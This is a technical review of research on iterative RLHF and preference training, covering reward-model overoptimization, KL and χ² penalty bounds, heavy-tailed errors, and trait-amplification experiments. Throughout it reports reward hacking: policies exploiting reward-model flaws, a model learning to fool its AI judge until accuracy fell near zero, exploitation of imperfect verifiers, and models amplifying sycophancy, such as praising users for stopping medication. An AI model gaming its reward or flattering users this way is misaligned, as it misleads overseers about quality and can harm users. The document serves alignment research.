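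Instead of pooling data, developers can combine the reward models from different rounds. The researchers tried averaging the models' scores, taking the lowest score, and averaging the models' weights. With 70-million-parameter reward models, averaging scores or weights gave no clear improvement over using the newest reward model alone. With 160 million parameters, averaging scores and taking the lowest score both did substantially better, and by the fourth round they worked almost as well as pooling the data.

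Whether the loop recovered from a mistake depended most on which policy each round started from. Restarting every round from the original model was the most reliable choice. When each round continued from the previous round's policy, the policy again exploited the reward model's flaws in the second round, and its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth, even though the reward models kept learning from clean labels. Wolf and colleagues attribute this partly to falling entropy, since a policy that has settled on a few answers no longer tries others that might score better.

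A compromise, which starts each round from a mixture of the previous round's starting and final policy weights, improved steadily but couldn't correct the seeds that had gone furthest wrong. So correcting the reward model doesn't automatically correct the policy. Roe and colleagues saw a similar difference between continued and restarted DPO runs.

In these continued runs, the KL penalty also measured divergence from the round's starting policy, so the reference moved along with the weights, and the experiment can't separate their effects. But with τ = 0.0001, the penalty was probably too weak for the choice of reference to matter much.

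Wolf and colleagues also explain why they can't guarantee that such a loop converges. They call a reward model stable if optimizing a policy against it and then retraining it on that policy's answers returns the same reward model. An existing theorem guarantees convergence to a stable reward model if, among other conditions, small changes in the reward model cause only small changes in the policy's answers. PPO doesn't generally satisfy that condition, because a slightly different reward model can have a very different optimal policy.

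### The same setup with wrong labels

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested the case that Wolf and colleagues left out, but for only one round. They used the same gold model and reversed 25% of its labels, because human annotators typically agree with each other only 60% to 75% of the time. They trained five small reward models on these labels with different random seeds. They then had the policy write up to 12,500 answers to a prompt and returned the one the reward models preferred.

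Averaging the five scores prevented a decline in the gold score when the labels were clean, but not when some were reversed. Taking the lowest of the five scores, or subtracting a penalty when they disagreed, prevented the decline in both cases. The improvement over a single reward model was about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. Label noise therefore gave the policy more flaws to exploit, but many of these flaws differed between reward models trained on the same data, so comparing the models could expose them. A bias in the labels would affect all five models, so comparing them would not reveal it.

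Neither study combines wrong labels with repeated retraining, so the gold-model experiments don't test the earlier predictions about how label errors carry over between rounds.

### How correct labels can still mislead the loop

Two papers from 2026 question whether fresh labels are enough, even when every label is correct. In *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) note that the policy writes the answers on which the reward model will next train. Standard training ignores this influence by treating the reward model as fixed. They derive the missing term, which lowers the reward for answers that the reward model currently overrates and raises it for those it underrates. A policy that accounted for its influence would gain nothing from exploiting a flaw that the next retraining will correct. They argue that without the term, the policy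 exploits the reward model's blind spots, and retraining on the resulting answers reinforces the errors.

The second step of this argument needs more than the missing term. If the labels are correct, training on an overrated answer should lower its score. The error persists when the reward model is too simple to represent the truth. Suppose that quality rises with length up to 300 words and falls symmetrically beyond that, and that the reward model can only learn whether longer or shorter is better. Labelers compare the policy's answers with reference answers of 100 words. Even at 400 words, the policy's answers are better than the reference answers, so every label correctly favors the longer answer. The reward model learns that longer is better, and without a KL penalty the policy's answers keep growing toward 500 words, where they are no better than the reference answers.

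In this example, comparing the current policy's answers with each other (fully on-policy comparison) corrects a mistake that comparisons with a fixed source don't reveal. Among answers of around 400 words, the shorter ones win, and the reward model learns to prefer them.

The experiments support the emphasis on capacity. In a simulation with a known true reward, Gauthier and colleagues trained a small neural network as the reward model on a buffer of the 50 most recent samples. The standard loop improved at first and then drifted away from the best action, while the corrected version reached it. The standard loop was most likely to fail when the network was too small to represent the true reward, and larger networks improved it substantially. Wolf and colleagues also found an advantage for larger reward models.

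Their test on a language model is less conclusive. They trained Llama-3.2-1B, a small model, for 500 steps, using a frozen copy of it as the source of correct labels. Another AI judge then compared the results on 817 questions that test truthfulness. Excluding ties, the corrected version beat the standard loop 63% of the time, but it uses the source of correct labels to select answers, which is an advantage in itself. A version that instead estimates the correction from successive reward models won 55% of the time, excluding 374 ties. That difference would narrowly miss the usual 5% significance threshold in a two-sided test. They don't report a comparison with the untrained model, so the test doesn't show whether the standard loop made the model worse or only improved it less than the corrected versions did.

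Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, describe a different problem, which can occur even when the labels are correct. A comparison records which answer is better but not why, so if a model's better answers happen to share an unwanted trait, training will teach it that trait too. To test this, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model so that, on some prompts, its good answers tended to mention "AI" and its poor ones didn't. GPT-4.1 then ranked the answers for helpfulness and harmlessness.

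When two answers were otherwise similar, GPT-4.1 preferred the one without the word 79% of the time. But in 41% of the training pairs the winner contained the word and the loser didn't, while the reverse was true in only 0.1%. Human labels showed a similar imbalance, 36% against 1.3%. After one round of either PPO or DPO, the share of answers with the word rose from 19% to nearly 100%.

Hahm and colleagues then ran five rounds of iterated RLHF much as Wolf and colleagues recommend, pooling all the comparisons and restarting from the initial model each time. The word spread as fast in the second and third rounds as in the first, more slowly in the fourth and much less in the fifth. By then, the model that supplied the new comparisons used the word in almost every answer, so both answers in a pair usually contained it and the reward model could no longer learn to favor it from those pairs.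 If none of the new pairs had the word only in the winning answer, the share of pairs in the pool that did would have fallen from 41% to about 14% by the fifth round.

This correction came late, and it slowed the improvement in the model's answers in the fifth round, because the pairs that taught the reward model to favor the word had also taught it what a good answer looks like. Dilution may not work in general. In a separate test, mixing 5% of such pairs into an ordinary preference dataset was enough to make the word spread about as strongly as it did with the original data.

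The researchers built this link between quality and the word into the model, and they say it is an open question whether it arises in ordinary training. The effect depended on the strength of the link. With a weak link, picking the best of 16 answers raised the share of answers containing the word from 11% to 33%, and with a negligible one it didn't raise the share.

### A loop that runs on user traffic

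*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a chat model that its developers improved over many versions in production, partly with reward models trained on user traffic. For successful versions, the reward models correctly predicted an improvement but overestimated its size. They predicted that the new version would beat the previous one in 53.6% to 57.6% of comparisons, while human evaluators preferred it in only 50.2% to 52.5%.

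In version 12, the developers optimized harder. The win rate according to the reward model trained on user traffic went above 70%, but users engaged less with the model in live tests. The developers concluded that the policy had started giving answers that the reward model scored unreliably. They now aim for a reward-model win rate of about 60% and treat 65% as the upper limit.

The developers found this failure because they measured engagement outside the loop, and they could fix it by going back to milder optimization. But engagement is an imperfect measure. If users engage more with flattery, the live tests would have counted a more flattering model as an improvement, and the same loop would have reinforced the flattery in the next version.

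## Whether a KL penalty limits the drift

*CharacterFlywheel* protected its chat model by limiting how strongly it was optimized. Preference training usually relies on the KL penalty for this. If the reference policy stays fixed and the labeler rarely makes extreme errors, the penalty limits how far wrong labels can move the policy. But the limit is loose at the weights developers often use, and the allowed drift grows every round if the reference moves. The penalty also restricts good changes as well as bad ones.

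### The limit with a fixed reference

Suppose the labeler's scores for any two answers to a prompt differ by at most R. Training could always choose the reference policy itself, which has a KL divergence of zero, so the optimal policy must do at least as well on the training objective:

(average r̂ under π) − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref) ≥ average r̂ under π_ref

The two averages differ by at most R, which gives

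KL(π ‖ π_ref) ≤ R/τ

For grades from 0 to 5, the limit is 5 at τ = 1 and 50 at τ = 0.1. The limit R²/(8τ²) is tighter if R is below 8τ.

Neither formula depends on the number of rounds. The limit holds even if the labeler changes between rounds, as long as its scores stay within the range. If a model grades its own answers from 0 to 5, the drift can't exceed R/τ even when the feedback gain is too high for the loop to settle near its start. But DPO trains only on wins and losses, so R is then the range of scores that would produce those win rates. That range is infinite for a labeler that always prefers the same answer.

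The KL divergence also limits how much the policy can gain from the labeler's mistakes. Write e(y) = r̂(y) − r*(y) for the error on an answer and ē for its average under the reference policy. Suppose the error is sub-Gaussian with scale σ, which roughly means that large errors are no more common than under a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Formally, the reference's average of exp(λ(e − ē)) is at most exp(λ²σ²/2) for every number λ. By the Donsker-Varadhan inequality, the average of any function f under π is at most the KL divergence plus the logarithm of the reference's average of exp(f). With f = λ(e − ē) and λ above zero, this becomes

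(average e under π) − ē ≤ KL/λ + λσ²/2

The right side is smallest at λ = √(2·KL)/σ, where it equals σ√(2·KL). The table shows this limit for σ = 1.

| KL divergence from the reference | Largest possible rise in the average error |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 25 | 7.1 |
| 200 | 20 |

The true reward therefore rises by at least the rise in r̂ minus σ√(2·KL). If σ = 1 and r̂ rises by 0.5 at a KL divergence of 0.02, the true reward has risen by at least 0.3. Developers can measure r̂ and the KL divergence, but they need trusted labels to estimate σ.

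The divergences in the last two rows are realistic. Anthropic's measured probability ratio of e^25 suggests a divergence of about 25, and in the first round of Wolf and colleagues' experiment, the gold score collapsed at a divergence of about 200. At those levels, the bound allows errors many times larger than the labeler's typical error on the reference's answers.

### Why small steps can add up to a large one

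Many developers replace the reference model with the current model after each round and monitor the divergence within the round. A small divergence in every round is weak evidence that the total divergence from the original model is small. KL divergence doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality, so the divergence from round 0 to round 2 can exceed the sum of the divergences in the two rounds.

With a frozen labeler and a moving reference, the log-odds grow linearly. For small steps, the KL divergence grows with the square of the shift:

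KL(π_T ‖ π_0) ≈ ½ · Var(r̂) · (T/τ)²

where Var(r̂) is the variance of the labeler's scores over the starting model's answers. If one round produces a divergence of 0.02, ten rounds produce about 2, a hundred times as much. The possible rise in the average error grows from 0.2 to 2. Each round looks as harmless as the first.

The formula is exact if the scores are normally distributed under the starting model. If there are only a few possible answers, growth slows once one of them has most of the probability. If the rounds push in unrelated directions, as accidental label errors do, the total grows roughly in proportion to T and reaches only about 0.2 after ten rounds.

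Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to the same set of answers. It never exceeds √(KL/2), so at a KL divergence of 0.02, each round can move at most 10% of the probability. Unlike KL divergence, total variation distance obeys the triangle inequality, so the limits for successive rounds add up. After ten rounds they total 100%, the maximum distance between any two policies, so this bound no longer limits the drift.

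Rare answers can make the total divergence from the starting model grow even faster than T². Suppose the starting model produces some kind of answer with probability e^−100, the first round raises this to 0.01%, and the second raises it to 0.5%. The divergence from the previous round's policy is 0.009 in the first round and 0.015 in the second. The divergence from the starting model after round two is 0.47, about 20 times the sum of those two.

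Exploited error can rise by at most σ_t√(2·KL_t) in round t, so one can instead add up these limits. But σ_t is the spread of the labeler's error on the answers of the previous round's policy, and the first round's data does not guarantee that it stays small. A frozen reward model may be accurate on the starting model's answers and much less accurate on those of round eight. With a frozen labeler and a moving reference, the only limit on the total divergence is T·R/τ, which rises every round.

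### When a few errors are enormous

The square-root limit requires large errors to be very rare. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines what happens when errors are instead heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential e^(−ct) as t grows.

They prove in their first theorem that any heavy-tailed distribution can be changed to have an arbitrarily high average while its KL divergence from the original stays arbitrarily small. The proof moves a small probability, c/t, to values above t, which raises the average by about c. The KL divergence is then about c/t times log(1/p), where p is the original probability of a value above t. For heavy tails, this product shrinks to zero as t grows.

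Suppose the labeler's error exceeds t with probability e^(−√t) under the reference policy. If a new policy writes answers with errors above 10,000 once in 1,000 times, the average error rises by about 10, at a KL divergence of 0.09 from the reference policy. If it writes answers with errors above a million once in 100,000 times, the average rises by the same amount at a divergence of only 0.01. If the errors followed a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, a rise of 10 would require a divergence of at least 50.

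A second theorem shows that when the reward is light-tailed, a bounded KL divergence bounds the average reward, and the change in that average goes to zero as the divergence does. A third extends the heavy-tailed result to language models, using the fact that the reward depends only on the finished text. Together, the theorems imply that if the true reward is light-tailed and the labeler's errors make r̂ heavy-tailed, some policies have almost no divergence from the reference and an arbitrarily high average r̂, but an average true reward no better than the reference's. The exact solution from the first section also fails in this case, because Z is infinite for every τ and no optimal policy exists.

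The fourth theorem is more encouraging. If the true reward and the error are independent and light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, then lowering τ toward zero raises the true reward without limit. Training multiplies an answer's probability by exp(r̂/τ), which equals exp(r*/τ) · exp(e/τ). When errors are independent of quality, the second factor doesn't change how quality is distributed, so training improves quality as fast as it would with a perfect labeler.

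Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that errors depend on quality in practice. In their example, quality follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1. The labeler has no average bias at any level of quality, but its errors have a standard deviation of 2 for ordinary answers, meaning those within one standard deviation of average. It scores all other answers exactly. If one keeps only answers with scores above a very high cutoff, nearly all of them are ordinary answers that the labeler overrated. Kwa and colleagues say the average quality of these answers approaches 0 as the cutoff rises. A direct calculation gives a limit of 1, the upper edge of the ordinary range, but either way quality stops rising while the scores continue to climb.

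### Are real reward models heavy-tailed?

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, which has 7 billion. They scored 30,000 strings of random tokens and 16,000 answers from a chat model. The scores mostly followed a bell curve, though Starling's scores for the random strings were ambiguous.

They also searched for strings with unusually high scores. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but its log-probability under the chat model was about −1,340. A policy that wrote it 1% of the time would raise average reward by only 0.02, at a KL divergence of 13 from the chat model. For these models, then, such strings added too little reward to justify the divergence. However, the search covered a tiny fraction of the more than 10^2000 possible strings, and light-tailed scores suggest but don't prove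 that the errors are light-tailed.

The theorem shows only that harmful policies exist when the tails are heavy, and training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think the danger is greater when developers cap the KL divergence or keep adjusting τ to hold it at a target. A policy under a cap gains more by making rare exploits more extreme than by improving ordinary answers. They also note that overoptimization happens in practice with reward models that look light-tailed, and they attribute this to dependence between error and quality.

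Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, tested a KL penalty with artificially heavy-tailed rewards. They trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on scores from a small reward model, after raising the size of each score to the power 6, 8 or 10 and keeping its sign. They treated a larger reward model's scores as the true reward. As the policy moved away from the reference, the true reward rose at first and then collapsed, while the altered scores generally continued to rise.

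Zhang and colleagues replaced the KL penalty with Rényi divergence, which for order q is the logarithm of the average of (π/π_ref)^q over the reference model's answers, divided by q − 1. It approaches KL as q approaches 1, and larger orders more heavily penalize answers that have become many times more probable than under the reference model. With orders from 2 to 10, the true reward typically rose and then leveled off. Results were similar when they trained a model to find meaningless strings that a larger reward model scores too highly.

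These experiments don't separate the effect of the penalty's type from the effect of its strength. Rényi divergence never falls as its order rises, so at the same weight (1 in all the main runs) it penalizes at least as heavily as KL. The paper's theorem limits how much the reward model's score can rise at a given divergence. That limit stays above zero even as the divergence approaches zero, so the theorem rules out runaway scores but not small drifts.

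Raising scores to a power also leaves their order unchanged, so a labeler that always picks the higher score would produce the same preference labels. In DPO, an answer overrated by 1,000 wins its comparisons just as one overrated by 10 does. Extreme scores are therefore mainly a danger when developers train directly on them, as in PPO.

### Penalties that charge more for unlikely answers

The chi-squared divergence (χ²) needs no assumption about tails beyond a finite variance. It is the average under π of π(y)/π_ref(y), minus 1. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality,

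(average e under π) − ē ≤ (standard deviation of e under the reference) · √χ²

KL averages the logarithm of the probability ratio, while χ² averages the ratio itself. In the example where one answer in 100,000 has an error above a million, KL is 0.01 but χ² has more than 400 digits.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that a KL penalty is too weak to stop a policy from overfitting to labels on answers the data barely covers. They propose χPO, which changes one function in the DPO loss to add a χ² penalty to the KL one. They prove that the number of comparisons χPO needs to match a good policy depends on how well the data covers that policy. The number DPO needs can depend instead on the worst-covered policy that training could choose.

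The guarantee assumes that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model with the true reward, so it covers errors from scarce data but not from a labeler's bias. Huang and colleagues prove that no method can achieve the same guarantee for general preferences, though a repeated version of χPO, in which the model competes with itself, achieves a weaker one.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, do allow a flawed reward. They assume only that, among the reference's answers, the labeler's score and the true reward have a positive correlation ρ. Measuring both rewards in their standard deviations under the reference, they prove that

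rise in r* ≥ (1/ρ) · [ rise in r̂ − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²) ]

If ρ is 0.8, χ² is 0.25 and r̂ rises by 0.4, the true reward rises by at least 0.125. If the right side is negative, the formula does not guarantee that the true reward rises.

The experiments covered policies trained in several simulated environments, with five random seeds each. In the language model test, a larger reward model supplied the true reward. In another test, a policy chose insulin doses for simulated diabetes patients, and its flawed reward put too much weight on saving money. The table shows the median true reward for each method at its best penalty weight, and higher is better.

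| Training | Language model | Insulin doses (thousands) |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 16.37 | −72.6 |
| No penalty | 9.16 | −599.0 |
| KL on the choice of action | 16.81 | −73.4 |
| χ² on the choice of action | 16.94 | −74.8 |
| KL on the situations and actions that result | not applicable | −48.9 |
| χ² on the situations and actions that result | not applicable | −47.6 |

For the language model, using a penalty mattered far more than choosing between χ² and KL. The difference between the two was 0.13, less than the standard deviation of 0.27 between the KL runs, although χ² gave more consistent results. In the insulin test, the important choice was what the penalty measured, because a policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step stays close to the reference policy's choices but leads to very different glucose levels. For a chatbot that writes one answer to one prompt, penalizing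 changes in its choices is equivalent to penalizing changes in what they lead to, but Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two to differ for models that hold long conversations or use tools.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider this guarantee weak against the worst possible true reward. They derive the worst case for every true reward with correlation ρ:

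rise in r* ≥ ρ · (rise in r̂) − √(1 − ρ²) · √(χ² − (rise in r̂)²)

The last term penalizes only movement that doesn't raise r̂. In the example above, this increases the guaranteed rise from 0.125 to 0.14. If r̂ rises by 0.5, the most possible at that χ², the guaranteed rise increases from 0.25 to 0.4. Across five simulated environments, their method consistently achieved higher worst-case reward than Laidlaw and colleagues' method.

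Both guarantees are relative to the reference policy, so a loop that updates its reference needs a positive correlation between the labeler's scores and the true rewards in every round. The correlation can turn negative during training, as in the earlier example with answers A, B and C. When all three are equally common, the correlation is 0.96, because the scores and the rewards are both much lower for C. Once the policy stops writing C, the correlation is −1, because the labeler prefers the worse of the two remaining answers. A χ² penalty against the newest reference would then slow the decline but not prevent it.

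### What the penalty doesn't see

The KL divergence that developers monitor is an average over prompts. Suppose that on one prompt in a thousand, the policy switches to an answer that had a probability of about 1 in 22,000 under the reference model (a log-probability of −10). The divergence on those prompts is 10, but the average rises by only 0.01.

Averaging divergence over prompts weakens caps and dashboards more than it weakens the penalty. The exact solution treats each prompt separately, and the reward on a rare prompt is averaged in the same way as its divergence, so the limit of R/τ holds for every prompt, however rare. But a developer who stops training when the average divergence reaches some value could miss a complete change on one subject, such as one that voters target in a coordinated attack.

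Even on a single prompt, a low KL divergence allows rare behavior to become much more common. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) studies models that train on the verdicts of imperfect checkers, and bounds how much more often the policy can exploit the checker than the reference does. If the reference exploits it 1% of the time and the KL divergence is 0.1, the policy can exploit it up to 8% of the time. The guarantee is useful only if the reference rarely exploits the checker. The penalty also depends only on the two policies' probabilities, so it is the same whether the favored answers are right or wrong.

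DPO's penalty is also limited because it acts only through the answers in the training pairs. Suppose the reference model gives the winner 10%, the loser 10%, and 80% to a third answer that is in no pair. One policy gives them 16%, 4% and 80%, and another gives them 4%, 1% and 95%. The DPO loss is the same for both policies because each makes the winner four times as likely as the loser. But the KL divergence from the reference is 0.039 for the first policy and 0.104 for the second, and the second makes the winner less likely than it was under the reference.

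Something like this happens in practice. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024) reports that the log-probability of preferred answers fell steadily during DPO training. Its proposed remedy, a loss term that rewards the policy for keeping those answers likely, did keep their log-probabilities higher. But Huang and colleagues prove that such a term is not enough for their guarantee to hold for policies like neural networks.

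Iteration closes part of this gap. If the third answer has become common, it will appear in the next round's pairs, and the labeler will judge it. This helps only if the labeler judges it correctly.

### What a fixed reference costs

The inequality that limits exploitation also limits improvement. If the true reward is sub-Gaussian with scale 1 under the reference, a policy at a KL divergence of 0.02 can have an average true reward at most 0.2 higher than the reference's. With a KL penalty of weight τ, a good answer that the reference writes once in a thousand times needs a score about 6.9τ higher than the usual answer's to become equally common. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that when the reference is weak, staying close to it caps performance, while lowering the penalty lets the policy exploit errors in the reward.

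In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) write that the penalty slows training and that some recent models trained with rule-based rewards have dropped it. Their experiments suggest that whether to use the penalty depends on the labeler. They trained two Qwen models on school mathematics problems, using either a rule that checks the final answer or a 1.5-billion-parameter AI judge that sees the correct answer. The table shows accuracy on test problems.

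| Labeler and model size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule, 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Rule, 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| AI judge, 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| AI judge, 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

With the rule, the smaller model scored eight points lower with the KL penalty than without it. With the judge and no penalty, the larger model learned to fool the judge, and the model's accuracy fell almost to zero. The KL penalty prevented this.

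The gradient penalty in the last column doesn't need a reference policy. It discourages policies for which a small change in the model's weights would change the reward a lot. Ackermann and colleagues argue that exploits often occur at such sharp peaks in the reward, but they acknowledge that the method could favor a flat region where the reward is wrong. A labeler's preference for length may be an error of this kind, since each extra sentence raises the score a little without creating a sharp peak.

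They also tested moving the reference by copying the current policy into it at regular intervals, while training on a summarization task against a frozen reward model. A gold reward model then compared the summaries with human-written ones. Moving the reference raised the win rate from 62.2% to 78.1% for a model with 1 billion parameters, and by 8 and 16 points for two others. It made no real difference for a fourth, at 82.0% against 82.5%.

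If moving the reference only weakened the penalty, as in the exact solution, a fixed reference with a smaller τ should do as well as a moving one. But for the 1-billion-parameter model, no fixed reference did, at any penalty weight they tried. They suggest that the long training between updates leads the policy to flatter regions, where the reward model is more accurate. So a moving reference can help within one training run, even though the exact solution predicts more exploitation. But in DPO, moving the reference helped two models slightly and hurt two others, and on a set of general instructions the largest model scored 49.2% with a moving reference and 52.8% with a fixed one.

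*Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (2024) proposes two ways to update the reference model in DPO. One copies the current model into the reference after a set number of steps. The other, a soft update, sets the reference to a weighted average of the two models' weights, with weight α on the current model.

A soft update may look like the partly moving reference that Chen and colleagues analyzed, but there the rest of the mixture is always the same fixed policy, while here it is the previous reference, which has itself moved. If mixing weights acted like averaging log-probabilities, the shift in the log-odds after T rounds with a frozen labeler would be

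D_T = g · (1 + α(T − 1))

where g is the one-round shift. At α = 0.5, this is 5.5g after ten rounds, and it continues to grow by half of g per round instead of leveling off. A soft update therefore slows the drift but doesn't limit it.

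## Experiments that measure amplification in language models

In theory, an error keeps growing if each round of training builds on the last, but stays limited if training keeps returning to the same starting point. Few experiments on language models run for enough rounds to test this. The most extensive experiment is by Roe and colleagues, who gave models an artificial trait and measured whether it grew as they repeatedly trained the models on their own outputs. Other researchers have measured answer length or reversed a known share of the labels.

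### Implanting a trait

Roe and colleagues used seven traits: mystical bliss, superstitious belief in luck, hopelessness, sycophancy, cynicism about human nature, pessimism about Nvidia's stock, and general misalignment taught through reckless financial advice. They produced a seed model by training an initial model on a few AI-written examples of one trait. They then trained each new model on the previous model's outputs for several cycles.

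After each cycle, the model answered 12 everyday questions, such as how to make friends or when to start a new project, and GPT-4o-mini scored each answer for the trait and for coherence. The 15-point threshold for amplification was set above the judge's random variation. One high score from the fourth cycle on is enough, so a brief spike counts as amplification. A run whose seed model already scores above 85 can never qualify.

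### Imitation rarely amplifies a trait

In two of the three kinds of training, each model learns to imitate text written by the previous model. Supervised finetuning uses answers to users' questions. Synthetic document finetuning uses free-form documents written from a neutral opening line, such as a headline about a teenager winning a science competition. In both, each cycle normally restarts from the initial model, so the trait can pass from one cycle to the next only through the text.

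Supervised finetuning sometimes amplified a trait, but small changes in the amount of data reversed the result. With 24 seed examples and 30 or 40 new answers per cycle, a small Qwen model became more and more superstitious. With 26 seed examples, the trait nearly disappeared by the sixth cycle. With 250 or 1,000 new answers per cycle, the bliss score stayed roughly constant. In some longer runs, the trait lasted at least 20 cycles without growing.

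In their document experiments, Roe and colleagues tested three traits on four models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The trait was amplified in 12 of 270 runs (about 4%): five for bliss, five for pessimism about Nvidia and two for misalignment. The clearest cases came from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on only 30 documents per cycle. With 50 documents, the trait held steady or decayed.

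They also repeated supervised runs with new random seeds to see whether amplification would recur. When they kept the original seed model, the trait amplified in 43 of 170 repeats, made up of 36 of 60 for hopelessness and 7 of 110 for the other traits. When they also retrained the seed model, the trait amplified in only 1 of 170 repeats.

That last figure mostly reflects how hard it is to implant a trait reliably with so little data. For hopelessness, going from 14 to 16 seed examples raised the seed model's score from about 5 to about 40, and two more examples raised it past 80. A retrained seed model could therefore easily lack the trait, leaving nothing to amplify. The repeats with the original seed model are better evidence of what happens once a model has a trait.

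### Preference training with the newest model as the winner

The third kind of training is a DPO loop, which Roe and colleagues ran on a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters. In the seed cycle, the model trains on 100 pairs. The winner in each pair is an example of the trait, and the loser is the initial model's answer to the same question. Each later cycle uses 40 to 160 pairs, in which the winner is always the latest model's answer and the loser is the initial model's. The model sees each pair once.

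They ran two versions of this loop. Each cycle starts from the previous cycle's model in the continued version and from the initial model in the restarted version. In both, the starting model is also the reference policy.

In the continued version, belief in luck and bliss grew strongly, reaching the top of the scale in some runs. Cynicism grew moderately and misalignment hardly at all. After the seed cycle, the luck and bliss scores were still about as low as the initial model's, so a developer who tested the model then would have found nothing wrong.

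The weight of the KL penalty, τ, ranged from 0.025 to 0.4. It affected how far a trait grew, but in the luck runs with at least 80 pairs per cycle, the trait grew at every weight. This agrees with the earlier result that a penalty toward a moving reference slows drift without limiting it. But the sweep didn't include strong penalties. Each pair pushes with strength 0.5 at the start. Once the log-odds have shifted by 5, the strength is 0.47 at τ = 0.025 and 0.12 at τ = 0.4, and it would be below 0.01 at τ = 1.

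A trait also grew when the losing answers came from the model two cycles earlier instead of from the initial model. Roe and colleagues expect this whenever the older model shows the trait less than the newer one, even if the difference is too small to appear in the scores.

In the restarted version, the scores for luck and cynicism stayed close to the initial model's. Roe and colleagues tried to amplify the trait with more data and different learning rates. It grew only when they combined a constant learning rate with a large dataset in each cycle, and it stopped growing after the second cycle. High learning rates mostly made the models incoherent.

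Continuing from the previous weights is not enough to amplify a trait. Roe and colleagues found no significant amplification when they trained one model on its own documents without restarting it. In supervised finetuning for hopelessness, continued and restarted runs were equally erratic. Both experiments trained the model to imitate text. Preference training also pushes the model away from the losing answer in each pair.

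### Weights or reference?

Restarting resets both the weights and the reference policy. Roe and colleagues ran only two of the four possible combinations, so their comparison doesn't show which change stops the growth. Wolf and colleagues' study of retrained reward models had the same limitation.

A rough calculation suggests that the weights matter more. Suppose the latest model writes a certain kind of answer twice as often as the initial model. That kind of answer then appears twice as often among the winners as among the losers. The score that best explains the labels is therefore

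r̂(y) = log[π_(t−1)(y)/π_0(y)]

The labels reward an answer for having already become more common. In the earlier model of a self-grading loop, this is a feedback gain of k = 1 with no constant push b. If D is the drift in log-odds so far, the training target is a drift of D/τ when the reference is the initial model and D + D/τ when it is the previous model. At τ = 0.1, these targets are 10D and 11D.

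The table shows the factor by which the drift changes per cycle if each cycle covers a twentieth of the distance to its target.

| Starting weights | Reference: previous model | Reference: initial model |
|---|---|---|
| Previous model | 1.5 | 1.45 |
| Initial model | 0.55 | 0.5 |

The drift grows by nearly half per cycle with either reference if the weights continue, but shrinks by nearly half if they restart. The choice of reference would matter more with a stronger penalty. At τ = 1, a fixed reference stops the growth even if the weights continue, because the target then equals the current drift.

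The calculation also implies that restarted runs can amplify drift if each cycle trains for long enough. At τ = 0.1, the drift grows if a cycle covers more than a tenth of the distance. This could explain why drift grew at first in the restarted run with a constant learning rate and more data, but not why it stopped growing.

The experiment is less informative about labeling mistakes, because no person or judge compares the answers. Roe and colleagues acknowledge that real users might stop rewarding a trait once it becomes extreme. The gain would then fall as the trait grew, and the loop could settle. Their results show how fast a loop can amplify an existing preference, but not how often a fallible judge would start or sustain such a loop.

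### Coherence

Amplification usually came with worse writing. In one supervised run, the model reached nearly the maximum score for belief in luck, but its answers were mostly repeated emojis. Models that became more hopeless repeated apologies or the user's question. Roe and colleagues call this tradeoff "a natural shield against exorbitant trait amplification", since developers are unlikely to release a model that writes this way.

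The protection is weaker in the DPO loop, where coherence scores fell only a little in most amplifying runs, though sentences were much shorter on average by the fourth cycle. Roe and colleagues also measured the branching factor, roughly the number of plausible next words at each step. In the luck runs, it rose along with the trait, so the models weren't just repeating a few stock answers.

Three of the luck runs lost much of their coherence, and their branching factor dropped sharply after the second or third cycle. All three combined a weak KL penalty with many pairs (τ = 0.025 with 120 or 160 pairs, and τ = 0.05 with 160). At τ = 0.1 and above, the branching factor did not drop as sharply, but the trait still grew. In these runs, a stronger KL penalty did more to preserve the quality of the writing than to prevent the change in behavior.

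In supervised runs that amplified sycophancy, the models still wrote fluent text, but they praised users for stopping their medication or replacing surgery with essential oils. A test for garbled text might not detect such a model.

### Growing answer length

Answer length is the trait developers most often report growing in ordinary preference training. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, for example, it more than doubled over two rounds. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2024) investigated the cause in *AIPO* by training a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on 60,000 pairs and changing one part of the process at a time. Some answers came from an existing dataset and others from the model itself. The labels came from GPT-4 or PairRM, a reward model that ranks answers. The table shows results on AlpacaEval 2 after one round.

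| Answers written by | Labeler | Average length in characters | Win rate | Win rate corrected for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other models | GPT-4 | 1,664 | 16.5% | 20.4% |
| Other models | PairRM | 1,623 | 16.4% | 20.8% |
| The model itself | PairRM | 2,198 | 25.2% | 23.7% |

Changing the labeler made little difference, but using the model's own answers increased length by 35% and raised the win rate by 8.8 points, or 2.9 points after correcting for length. Much of the apparent improvement therefore came from the AI judge's preference for longer answers.

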